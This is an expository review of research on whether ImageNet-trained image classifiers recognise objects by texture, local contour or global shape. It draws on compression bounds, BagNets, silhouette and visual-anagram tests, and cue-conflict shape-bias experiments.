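Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained the first meaningful guarantee of this kind for ImageNet-1k. They took MobileNet, a small convolutional network, removed two thirds of its weights and rounded the rest to a few allowed values. They also subtracted bits for precision in the weights that does not affect the predictions. This reduced the network from 5.93 MiB to 350 KiB, or 2.9 million bits, less than a quarter of the length of the plain labels. The compressed network labelled 65 per cent of the training photographs correctly. The simple formula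 above would give a bound of more than 100 per cent, so they used a tighter version, which guaranteed with 95 per cent confidence that the network would mislabel fewer than 96.5 per cent of new photographs. Guessing would mislabel 99.9 per cent, and the network's measured error was about 40 per cent.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks much further by restricting how the weights could change during training. They wrote the weights as

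θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of numbers much shorter than θ. Training changes only w. A receiver can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed, so only w has to be sent, with its entries rounded. For ImageNet-1k this gave a network of 46.3 kilobytes and a bound of 93.5 per cent. At that size the simple formula allows a gap of about 32 percentage points between training error and true error. The compressed network must therefore have mislabelled well over half of its training photographs, and this accounts for most of the bound.

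A bound of 40.9 per cent in the same work seems much stronger, but Lotfi and colleagues advise against using it as an explanation. They got it by first training a network on part of the data, then counting only the later changes to its weights. The bound therefore does not explain what the network learned in the first stage, which could be nearly everything.

In another comparison, they trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each with 500,000 parameters, on CIFAR-10. The convolutional network compressed better on ordinary pictures. When they shuffled the pixels, it compressed much less and had a worse bound than the fully connected network, which does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. When they shuffled the labels, neither network compressed enough to give any guarantee.

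This experiment partly identifies the structure. The convolutional network's advantage came from regularities among neighbouring pixels, which its small shared filters can use. But shuffling pixels destroys the texture of fur as well as the curve of a wheel rim and the outline of a car, so the experiment can't separate texture from shape. Lotfi and colleagues also found that networks with rotation built into their architecture compressed better on rotated digits. However, those digits were rotated as flat pictures, and rotating an object in depth would also bring new surfaces into view.

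### A texture rule and a shape rule

Even if a network had found the shortest possible description of the labels, it could still be relying on texture. Consider an invented example with two equally common classes. A texture rule takes 1,000 bits to write down and gives the wrong label for 10 per cent of photographs. A shape rule takes 10,000 bits and is wrong for 5 per cent. To send the labels exactly, the sender transmits a rule and then corrects its errors. For an error rate e, the corrections cost

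H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per label, which is 0.469 for the texture rule and 0.286 for the shape rule. For n photographs the totals are 1,000 + 0.469n and 10,000 + 0.286n. The shape rule saves 0.183 bits per label but costs 9,000 bits more at the start, so it gives the shorter description only beyond about 49,000 photographs.

A sender could also transmit both rules. If their errors are independent, knowing both predictions shortens the corrections to about 0.171 bits per label. The table gives the totals in bits for these invented rules.

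| Photographs | No rule | Texture rule | Shape rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,700 | 12,900 | 12,700 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 24,400 | 24,300 | 19,600 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 47,900 | 38,600 | 28,100 |

With 10,000 photographs, the shape rule gives a longer description than using no rule, even though it is more accurate than the texture rule. Combining the two rules gives a shorter description than the texture rule alone once there are about 34,000 photographs. The shape rule alone needs many more photographs to do so, and it is never the shortest option in this example. More data can make shape worth learning, but texture remains useful because it corrects some of the shape rule's mistakes.

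ImageNet-1k has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, which seems to favour short rules. But a network that could represent solid objects and rotate them might use the same machinery for all thousand classes, so the bits needed to describe it would be spread over 1.28 million labels. This is the strongest form of the compression argument. Whether it succeeds depends on how many bits the machinery would take and how many errors it would prevent beyond those that texture and local shape cues already prevent. Nobody has measured either quantity for ImageNet-1k.

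### Simplicity bias and availability

Gradient descent favours the features it can reach most easily, rather than searching directly for the shortest description. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this bias in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, the 0 always came with a car and the 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. When they randomised the digits in test pictures, the accuracy of standard convolutional networks fell to about chance, even though the vehicles still indicated the right answer. Randomising the vehicles instead had almost no effect on accuracy.

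The shortest description would also use only the digit here, because adding the vehicle would make the description longer without removing any errors. But in artificial data, the networks kept relying on the simplest feature even when a more complex one predicted the labels better. With enough examples, the more complex feature would give a shorter description overall, because correcting fewer errors would save more bits than the longer rule adds, as with the shape rule in the invented example. A trained network can therefore learn a simpler rule than the one that gives the shortest description.

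*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how *predictive* a feature is, meaning how reliably it indicates the training label, from how *available* it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers generated data with two hidden features and varied both properties independently. Linear models showed little bias toward the more available feature, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to make a network rely too much on it at the expense of the more predictive one. Making a feature more available also increased a network's reliance on it in tests with more natural images.

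In the photograph of a car, texture is probably the more available feature. A unit in an early layer can respond to the mesh of the grille, whereas a unit that responds to the car's three-dimensional shape would have to do so whichever way the car faced. This would help explain why many classifiers rely on texture when it conflicts with shape. But neither group tested a three-dimensional feature, so their results support this reasoning only indirectly.

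### Whether compression forces abstraction

In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin takes a more optimistic view of compression, drawing on language models. Lossless formats preserve every detail, while lossy ones permanently discard some. Conklin argues that a lossless format memorises, whereas a lossy format "is forced to abstract", because discarding detail brings similar things closer together in the compressed space. Language models reduce tens of terabytes of text to gigabytes of weights, and he attributes their ability to handle unfamiliar prompts to this loss. On his account, a good compression keeps only the information that helps to predict a target.

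An image classifier's target is the label, so a perfect compression in Conklin's sense would keep only a particular car's class and discard everything else about it, including the direction it faces and the shape of its far door. Abstracting from viewpoint would then mean losing three-dimensional information. The network might compute the car's three-dimensional shape at an earlier stage, but only if it had no easier way to find the class.

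Lossy compression does not always require knowledge of objects either. In Conklin's example, a JPEG file is about eight times smaller than the raw photograph because it omits fine variations in colour that people can hardly see. His argument is stronger for language models, because knowledge of many subjects helps a model predict the next word of any text on the internet.

Participants in one online exchange also disputed whether recognition has a compact core. One argued that it does not, because recognising a cat depends on many separate things, including whiskers, ears, fur and tails, and compressing this knowledge would lose some of it. Another replied that engineers routinely shrink classifiers to a tenth or a hundredth of their size to run them on phones. The first answered that shrinking a network only removes redundant weights and does not find a better way to represent the data.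 The second said this was not true of distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. A third pointed out that a simple learning algorithm can produce very complicated heuristics, and asked whether vision needs megabytes, gigabytes or terabytes of them.

The compressed networks partly answer the third participant's question. The network that Zhou and colleagues reduced to 350 KiB labelled about 60 per cent of validation photographs correctly, so moderately accurate recognition of a thousand classes takes less than a megabyte. This supports the claim that classifiers contain a lot of redundancy. It is also compatible with the first participant's picture of many separate features, because 350 KiB divided equally among the classes is about 2,900 bits per class, enough for a short list of parts and textures.

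### Simplicity depends on the language

The idea of a shortest description also faces a philosophical objection. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) examine claims that neural networks generalise because training favours simple solutions. Classical learning theory has theorems about the simplicity of a *class* of models, meaning roughly how few different patterns of labels the class can fit. If the class is simple in this sense, performance on the training data is a good guide to performance on new data, even if every model in the class is complicated. The recent explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the particular network that training produces. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual models, and argue that calling this bias towards simplicity "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption look like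 a familiar principle.

The length of an individual model depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with terms for cylinders, blocks and rotations, "a block with a smaller block on top and wheels at the sides" is a short description of a car, while the mesh of its grille might take a long one. A convolutional network is built from small filters applied at every position, and in that language the mesh has a short description and the solid has a long one. The texture rule in the invented example was shorter only because the example was set up that way, and another language could reverse the order.

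A common reply, which is correct in the limit, is that the choice of language stops mattering with enough data because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. But all the labels of ImageNet-1k can be described using ResNet-50 in 2.8 million bits, and it is unclear whether the length of a translator between filters and solids would be negligible compared with that.

Sterkenburg and colleagues apply the same criticism to the compression bounds. The bounds are valid theorems, but they are tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in a code chosen beforehand. Lotfi and colleagues attribute these short descriptions to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data, which is an assumption that does not follow from the theorem. The objection concerns why networks generalise and does not affect the measurements, which show that these particular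 networks can compress the labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also suggest that the way people collect and organise data may help put simple patterns into it. ImageNet's photographs came from web searches, so the pictures of one class may share typical backgrounds or camera angles as well as the form of the object, and a network can use any of these to shorten the description of the labels.

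## Experiments with small patches and altered outlines

If texture and local shape are enough to tell most of the ImageNet-1k classes apart, a network limited to those cues should still score well. Researchers have built such networks, and their accuracy shows how well images can be classified from local evidence alone. ResNet-50 may still rely on different evidence, such as the outline of a car, even where the grille would be enough. To find out what ordinary networks rely on, other researchers hid most of a picture, rearranged its parts or roughened its edges, and recorded which labels stayed the same.

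### Networks limited to small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, named their networks BagNets after an older method called bag of features. A bag-of-features program counts how often each of a fixed list of small image features occurs in a picture and chooses a class from the counts alone, much as one might guess a document's subject from its word counts. On ImageNet, the best of these programs had the correct label among their top five answers for about 75 per cent of images.

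A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 × 1 filters replace most of the 3 × 3 filters. Because 1 × 1 filters do not widen the receptive field, Brendel and Bethge could cap it at 9, 17 or 33 pixels, compared with 483 in ResNet-50, by choosing how many 3 × 3 filters to keep. Like ResNet-50, a BagNet averages its class scores over all positions, but each score comes from a single patch the size of its receptive field. In BagNet-33, no unit receives input from two points more than 33 pixels apart, so none can relate the front wheel of a large car to the rear one. Rearranging the patches without changing their contents would leave the average score the same.

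The table shows how often the correct label was among the first five answers. The accuracies come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which compares all three BagNets with ResNet-50.

| Network | Width of receptive field | Share of a 224 × 224 image | Correct label in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 0.16% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 0.58% | 80.3% |
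| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | all of it | 92.9% |

Brendel and Bethge report a slightly higher figure of 87.6 per cent for BagNet-33. BagNet-17 is about as accurate as AlexNet, the convolutional network whose success in 2012 made deep learning the standard approach to image recognition.

Because the image score is a plain average of patch scores, researchers can see exactly which patches produced a label. For the tench, a large fish, the strongest evidence was often fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to hold the fish up. BagNets detected flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by the text on the cover, which led them to confuse book jackets with printed T-shirts. In one picture, BagNet-33 labelled a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of the green edges of sliced cucumber. The exact size of the patch scores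 mattered little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each score with a one or a zero, depending on whether it passed a threshold, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points at the best thresholds.

These results show that, at least on ordinary photographs, small patches are enough to predict most ImageNet-1k labels without global shape or three-dimensional structure. But this depends on the photographs keeping their original textures. When *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* repainted every photograph in the style of an unrelated painting and trained new networks on the results, BagNet-9 scored 10.0 per cent on repainted pictures and ResNet-50 scored 79.0 per cent.

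Even on ordinary photographs, the wider receptive field removes nearly half of the errors. BagNet-33 leaves the correct label out of its top five answers for 13.6 per cent of images, compared with 7.1 per cent for ResNet-50. Some of that gain may come from global shape, and some from larger patterns or the background. *Shape or Texture* (2021) hints that shape contributes. It compared ResNet-50 with the three BagNets and found that networks with smaller receptive fields had fewer units that encoded shape and more that encoded texture.

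### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets

Two networks can agree on most labels but reach them in different ways, so Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with ordinary networks in several respects. The closest match was VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network that predates ResNet-50. Its class scores correlated at 0.70 with those of BagNet-9, 0.79 with those of BagNet-17 and 0.88 with those of BagNet-33.

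One test used pictures scrambled by a texture-synthesis algorithm, which starts from noise and builds an image with the same overall statistics of hidden activations as the original photograph. The result keeps many local details of an object but scatters them. VGG-16 labelled 90.1 per cent of the original pictures correctly and 79.4 per cent of the scrambled ones, while people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. This is good evidence that VGG-16 needs little information about global shape. But the test somewhat favours the network, because the algorithm preserves the kind of statistics that such a network computes. The algorithm also fails to produce usable textures with ResNets, so the test cannot show whether ResNet-50 behaves the same way.

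A second test works for any network. In a BagNet, patches contribute separately to the score. If hiding the grille lowers the car score by 2 and hiding a distant wheel lowers it by 3, hiding both must lower it by 5. In general, for changes δ_i to parts of an image x that lie further apart than the receptive field,

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σ_i δ_i) = Σ_i [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ_i)],

where ℓ is the score for the class. A network that checked how the wheels were placed relative to the roof would break this equation, because the effect of hiding a wheel would depend on whether the roof was visible. Brendel and Bethge replaced a quarter of each image with patches of average colour, first one patch at a time and then all at once, and correlated the two sides of the equation across images. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks, including the ResNets,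 showed more.

They also masked the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13 per cent of the image, that a BagNet scored as most important. With squares chosen by BagNet-17, the average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in the deeper ResNet-152. With squares chosen by the best of four standard methods that inspect the tested network itself, it fell only to 0.16, 0.38 and 0.48. Patches that matter to a BagNet therefore matter to ordinary networks too. This is limited evidence that ordinary networks rely on local cues, because those patches mostly lie on the object, and covering parts of the object should also hurt a network that uses its shape.

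Together, the tests support a strong conclusion about VGG-16 and a more limited one about ResNet-50. Brendel and Bethge wrote that many networks follow a bag-of-features strategy "at least in part", and ResNets measurably depart from it because they show interactions between distant parts of an image.

### The smallest sufficient set of pixels

Another way to measure reliance on small regions is to take an ordinary network and remove as much of the picture as possible without changing the network's label. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) did this with CIFAR-10. Convolutional networks labelled pictures very accurately from a selected 5 per cent of their pixels. People given the same pixels were right 19.2 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 10 per cent, but they were right about 94 per cent of the time with the full pictures.

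Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, made a similar measurement with newer networks and ImageNet-1k photographs. Their method divides a photograph into four regions and covers every combination of them with a constant value. It keeps the combinations that still produce the original label, divides their regions further and repeats the test. After 20 runs from different random divisions, each pixel has a score for how much it contributed to the label. The method then restores pixels to a blank image, highest scores first, until the network gives the original label again. The restored pixels form an approximately minimal sufficient set.

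The researchers compared 15 networks on 1000 photographs. EVA and ViT are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let information pass between any two of them. The others are convolutional, including ConvNeXt-V2, a modernised relative of ResNet. The table gives the average size of the sufficient sets for the 500 photographs from the validation set.

| Family | Sufficient share of the image | Accuracy of first answer |
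|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

On a 224 × 224 image, 5 per cent is the area of a square about 50 pixels wide. The sets also differed in position. Their overlap can be measured as twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes, which gives 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixels in common. The overlap between the best ConvNeXt and the best ResNet-152 averaged 0.16, and no pair of families exceeded about 0.30. Different networks can evidently classify the same object from different parts of it. The most accurate networks all classified a photograph of a grey fox as a hyena, and none of their sets included the black-tipped tail that a person might have used to identify the animal.

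Kelly and colleagues call the large networks "myopic" and suggest that they may be overfitting. Their own discussion also partly supports a more favourable reading. A mostly blank image is unlike anything in training, so a network that still labels it correctly may be better at coping with missing information. People can also recognise a car from one wheel and still use its outline when they see the whole car. The method finds one set of pixels that is enough to produce the label, but other pixels may also affect the label in the full picture. It does not separate texture from local shape either, because a patch containing a beak has both. It does show that small regions can be enough for networks other than BagNets, including recent ones with weights from early 2024. The networks that needed the fewest pixels were among the most accurate.

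### Objects without their usual surfaces

An experimenter can test whether a network can use shape at all by keeping an object's shape and removing everything else. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments of this kind with AlexNet and VGG-19, a 19-layer network similar to VGG-16. Both networks had learned the ImageNet-1k classes from ordinary photographs. Half of the test objects were animals and half were artefacts (manufactured objects such as hammers and trombones). In pilot tests, people could readily name the objects.

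In the first experiment, the researchers filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a camel with a zebra's stripes. The second used photographs of 20 glass figurines, the third used 40 black outlines on white, and the fourth used the silhouettes from the first experiment in plain black. The table shows how many images VGG-19 labeled correctly, where the correct label is the one that matches the shape.

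| Pictures | Correct first answer | Correct label in first five |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes with another object's texture | 5 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Glass figurines | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Outlines | 0 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Black silhouettes | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

AlexNet's top five labels included the correct one for 15 black silhouettes, one outline and none of the figurines. The researchers did not test it on the textured silhouettes.

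Only four of VGG-19's first answers for the textured silhouettes matched the surface texture, and often its answer matched neither shape nor texture. For an aeroplane covered in otter fur, it answered "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". When the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two intended labels, the shape label was more probable for 14 of the 20 artefacts but only three of the 20 animals. This may be because artefacts of one class come in many colours and materials, while an animal's coat varies less. Animals also bend and change posture, which makes their outlines less reliable.

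VGG-19's errors on glass figurines mostly reflected the surface material, and it often labelled the figurines as water jugs, goblets or other kitchen objects. It included "grand piano" among its first five answers for one glass piano but failed on five others. For the outlines, its first five answers included "envelope" 19 times, presumably because envelopes are white with thin dark lines.

The black silhouettes are the main evidence against the claim that these networks ignore shape. Ranking the correct class among the top five of 1000 for half of the pictures would be nearly impossible without some information from the contour. In one error, a black bear drawn with mostly straight edges produced the answers "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall. Baker and colleagues therefore proposed that the networks use short stretches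 of contour, such as the curve of a French horn, but not how those stretches fit together.

### Rearranged parts and jagged edges

The fifth experiment tested this proposal with six silhouettes: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. VGG-19's top five answers for each one included the correct label. In one version, the researchers cut each object into parts and rearranged them, which preserved most of the local contours but destroyed the global shape. In the other, they left the parts in place and gave the whole contour a sawtooth edge, which disrupted the local contours but kept the global shape.

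Ten people viewed each rearranged silhouette for one second and wrote down what it was, and ten others did the same with the jagged ones. Both groups then repeated the task without a time limit. Intact silhouettes of 24 other objects appeared among the altered ones.

| Silhouettes | VGG-19, correct label in first five | People, one second | People, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 97% | 95% |
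| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
| Jagged edges | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

People's results on intact silhouettes come from the group that also saw the rearranged ones. For the rearranged silhouettes at one second, the paper's text gives 23 per cent in one place, but the results for the six objects average 28 per cent, which matches the abstract.

Rearranging the parts made the objects nearly unrecognisable to people but had little effect on VGG-19's answers. The only label it lost was "shirt", and "sweatshirt" was still among the first five. But on average, the network gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability for the intact silhouette as for the rearranged one. Jagged edges had a much larger effect, reducing the probability by a factor of 59 and lowering the correct label to an average rank of 96.

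The most persuasive result in the study is that VGG-19 kept five of the six labels after the arrangement of the objects' parts was gone. It could not have done so if it had recognised these objects by that arrangement. The results with jagged edges are harder to interpret, because the sawtooth both removes useful contours and adds a misleading local pattern. VGG-19 often labelled these pictures as poodles, curly-coated retrievers and Scotch terriers, apparently because the edges resembled curly fur. A network that used both local and global shape might make the same mistakes if it gave more weight to the local pattern.

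The researchers also tested only six objects, which they chose because the network already labelled them correctly. The scoring favoured VGG-19, which had five attempts from a fixed list, while people had to produce one name of their own. Some people may have recognised the pieces of a violin but been unwilling to call the result a violin. Every participant remarked that the rearranged objects were not real versions of the originals. These differences could explain part of the gap in accuracy, but not why the two alterations had opposite effects on people and on the network.

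### Whether unfamiliar pictures explain the failures

ImageNet-1k consists almost entirely of photographs, so a network may fail on a silhouette or an outline simply because it has never been trained on one, whereas people have seen drawings, signs and shadows all their lives. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* raises this objection to such tests. The effect of colour in the fourth experiment makes the objection more plausible. VGG-19 had the right label in its first five answers for 20 of the 40 black silhouettes, but for only seven when the same shapes were white on black, and nine when they were red on white. The additional failures must have come from the colouring, since the shapes did not change. Baker and colleagues noted that black figures resemble photographs of objects against a bright light, and the training set may well contain some of those.

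Poor accuracy on glass figurines or outlines is therefore weak evidence that a network has no information about shape, because it may have the information and be unable to apply it to pictures of this kind. This objection applies less to the rearranged silhouettes. A scrambled silhouette of a camel is at least as unlike the training photographs as an intact one, and unfamiliarity doesn't explain why a network classifies both correctly.

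A more direct answer is to train networks on the unfamiliar pictures. Baker, Lu and colleagues did this with AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 in *Local features and global shape information in object classification* (2020). They took networks trained on ImageNet and retrained them to tell outlines of circles from outlines of squares, using up to 16,000 pictures in which the shapes varied in size and position. In one version they retrained only the last layer of weights, which tested whether the features the network had already learned were enough for the task. In the other, they let all the weights change. AlexNet's error rate on new circles and squares was 1.7 per cent in the first version and 1.0 per cent in the second, so it could evidently process outlines.

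Another experiment used large squares whose sides were made of small half-circles, and large circles made of small corners. AlexNet labelled every square a circle. It labelled the circles as squares unless the corners were very small, in which case they may have blended into a smooth curve. Retraining the last layer or the whole network did not change these answers. VGG-19 also classified six of the eight test pictures by their local elements.

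Unfamiliarity with outlines cannot explain this pattern. But in the training pictures, every circle was curved everywhere and every square had straight sides and corners, so either the local rule or the global rule was enough to classify every picture. The networks used the local one, much as networks in the experiments on simplicity bias used the simplest of several sufficient features. This is evidence of a preference, which may change with the training data. When Baker and colleagues trained networks on circles and squares made of many different elements, so that the elements no longer indicated the answer, the networks classified by global shape much more often. After further tests, the researchers concluded that even these networks relied on statistical properties of the elements and were insensitive to their spatial arrangement.

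### Drawings of impossible objects

Heinke, Wachman and colleagues (2021), in *A failure to learn object shape geometry*, used a task that bears more directly on three-dimensional structure than flat shapes such as circles and squares do. They took 40 line drawings of solid objects with flat faces and changed one part of each to make an object that could not exist in space, like the Penrose triangle, which is made of three joined bars. Each corner of an impossible drawing can look correct on its own, so to detect the problem an observer has to combine the corners into a single solid and find that they do not fit.

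The researchers trained six kinds of convolutional network to separate possible from impossible drawings. They tested each kind with random starting weights and with weights already trained on ImageNet, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The 24 people in the main analysis, who had only six practice trials, were right 86.7 per cent of the time. The best network, an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, was right 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

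Even this modest success depended partly on a flaw in the drawings. The impossible objects were slightly smaller, leaving an average of 26,051 background pixels, compared with 23,769 for the possible ones. After the researchers rescaled the drawings to reduce this difference, the networks scored between 45.6 and 54.5 per cent. With the original drawings, the networks had apparently learned to use the area of the background, which requires no knowledge of three-dimensional shape.

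The failure is less informative than it looks, because each network had only 64 drawings to learn from. Rotating, mirroring and rescaling them produced 6,400 training images but no new objects. People could understand the task from a verbal instruction, whereas the networks had to infer what "impossible" meant from the drawings. One reviewer suggested training on an equally small set in which the two classes did not differ in global shape. If the networks learned that distinction, the amount of data would be a less likely cause of the failure. Heinke and colleagues replied that no such set could exist, because impossibility always depends on global shape. That is true, but a different distinction between the same kinds of drawing would have served as the control. They also argued that people need no special training, and that a much larger training set would make the comparison unfair. Their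 results show that ImageNet training does not provide geometric features that networks can put to use after seeing only 64 drawings, but leave open whether convolutional networks can learn the geometry of solids.

### Visual anagrams

The results on silhouettes and outlines come from AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014) and ResNet-50 (2015). There is no good reason to assume that these results apply to the networks of 2025 and 2026, which differ in size, architecture and training. Kelly and colleagues found that small regions are enough for more recent networks, but this leaves open whether those networks can also use the arrangement of parts when a task requires it.

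*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) introduces a test designed for that purpose. The test has 72 pairs of pictures showing animals from nine categories, such as bear, frog and wolf. Each pair is a visual anagram, meaning that both pictures are made from the same pieces, so an observer needs the arrangement to tell them apart. A network that added up evidence from each piece without regard to position would give both pictures nearly the same scores, so it could label at most one of them correctly.

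This avoids two weaknesses of the rearranged silhouettes. Each arrangement depicts a recognisable animal, so both pictures have a correct answer, and a network that kept five of six old labels could not pass by ignoring the change. The two pictures also have similar surfaces, so a difference in results between them is harder to attribute to unfamiliar colours or materials. For a human baseline, the researchers showed people all 144 pictures in random order for 750 milliseconds each, followed by half a second of random grey pixels to stop the image from lingering. People then chose one of nine icons, so guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

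The resulting measure, the configural shape score, concerns shape alone. Shape bias measures how often a network classifies an image by shape when texture points to another class, so a network could have a low shape bias and still be good at using the arrangement of parts. The comparison revealed differences between vision models that measures like shape bias can hide, which is a reason not to treat "neural networks" as a single group in this dispute. A high configural shape score would still be evidence only that a network uses global shape in the flat image.

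## Experiments that oppose or remove shape and texture

A car's outline and its surface texture nearly always indicate the same label. To test which one a network relies on, experimenters can make pictures in which the two indicate different labels, or weaken one and measure how much accuracy the network loses. These methods have produced apparently opposite results for ResNet-50. Tests with conflicting shape and texture suggested that it classifies mostly by texture, but it kept most of its accuracy on photographs with much of the texture smoothed away.

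### Cats with elephant skin

Robert Geirhos and colleagues built the first widely used test of this kind for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes: animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and aeroplane) and household objects (chair, clock, oven, knife, bottle and keyboard). They also chose 48 texture images, three per class. For animals these were mostly patches of skin or fur, and for manufactured objects they often showed many of the same object, such as bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that all four networks they studied classified correctly.

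A method called style transfer then merged a photograph with a texture image. It adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the picture produces roughly the right activations in a trained convolutional network. Some of these activations should match those of the photograph position by position, which preserves the layout of the object. The others only have to match the texture image in their overall statistics,

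G_ij = Σ_p f_i(p) · f_j(p),

where f_i(p) is the activation of map i at position p. G_ij is large if patterns i and j tend to occur in the same places, but the sum discards where those places are. The result is a cue-conflict image, which joins the shape of one class with the texture of another. For a tabby cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent, and its next two answers were a lemur and a black swan.

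Ten people classified the 1280 pictures. Each trial showed a small square in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, the picture for 200 milliseconds, and then random noise for 200 milliseconds to limit further processing. People had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The researchers favoured neither cue in their instructions and told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers mapped the networks' thousand ImageNet-1k labels to the same 16 classes, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

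Shape bias is the number of correct shape answers divided by the number of answers that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9 per cent, AlexNet 42.9, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. Unfamiliar images are less likely to explain the networks' low scores here than they were for silhouettes and line drawings, because a cue-conflict image still has the rich surface detail of a photograph.

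### Training on repainted photographs

To test whether the preference for texture comes from the architecture or the data, Geirhos and colleagues used the same repainted version of ImageNet-1k that they had used to train BagNets. They had repainted each photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so its surface texture no longer indicated its class. The test images were made with a different style-transfer method, so a network could not score well merely by getting used to one method.

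A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. Without further training, it also had the correct label among its top five answers for 82.6 per cent of ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs did so for only 16.4 per cent of repainted ones. The architecture can therefore learn a strong preference for shape, but classifying ordinary photographs doesn't require one.

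The researchers also trained ResNet-50 on both sets together and then again on ordinary photographs alone. Its first answer was correct for 76.7 per cent of ordinary photographs, compared with 76.1 for the standard network, and it was a better starting point for a system that locates objects. They attributed such gains to greater reliance on shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that cast doubt on this explanation. Joint training raised the shape bias from the standard network's 22 per cent to 37, but the further training on ordinary photographs, which produced the most accurate version, brought it back down to 23.

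### Crops, blur and training goals

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for less drastic ways than repainting to change a network's preference for shape or texture. They first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn, using large letters made of small copies of another letter. The same 26 letters appear at both sizes, so naming the large letter and naming the small one are equally hard in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned the large letter with less data and in less time.

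The researchers then tested how varying the photographs during training affects shape bias. Standard training takes a random crop from each photograph, sometimes only 8 per cent of its area, and enlarges it. Such a crop may contain a car's grille but not its outline. Replacing random crops with central crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Colour distortion, blur and noise also raised it, because they make surface detail less reliable. The table shows the results of adding one change after another.

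| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Correct first answer on ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The final network matched the shape in 38.3 per cent of cue-conflict images, up from 11.7 per cent, so it had become much better at using shape as well as worse at using texture. Its accuracy on hand-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent.

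The training goal had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues took networks trained without labels, froze their convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top. A ResNet-50 first trained to predict how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for one trained on labels. One trained with SimCLR, which rewards a network for producing similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph, reached 37.0 per cent. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations reached 40.4 per cent, so the alterations probably mattered more than the training goal.

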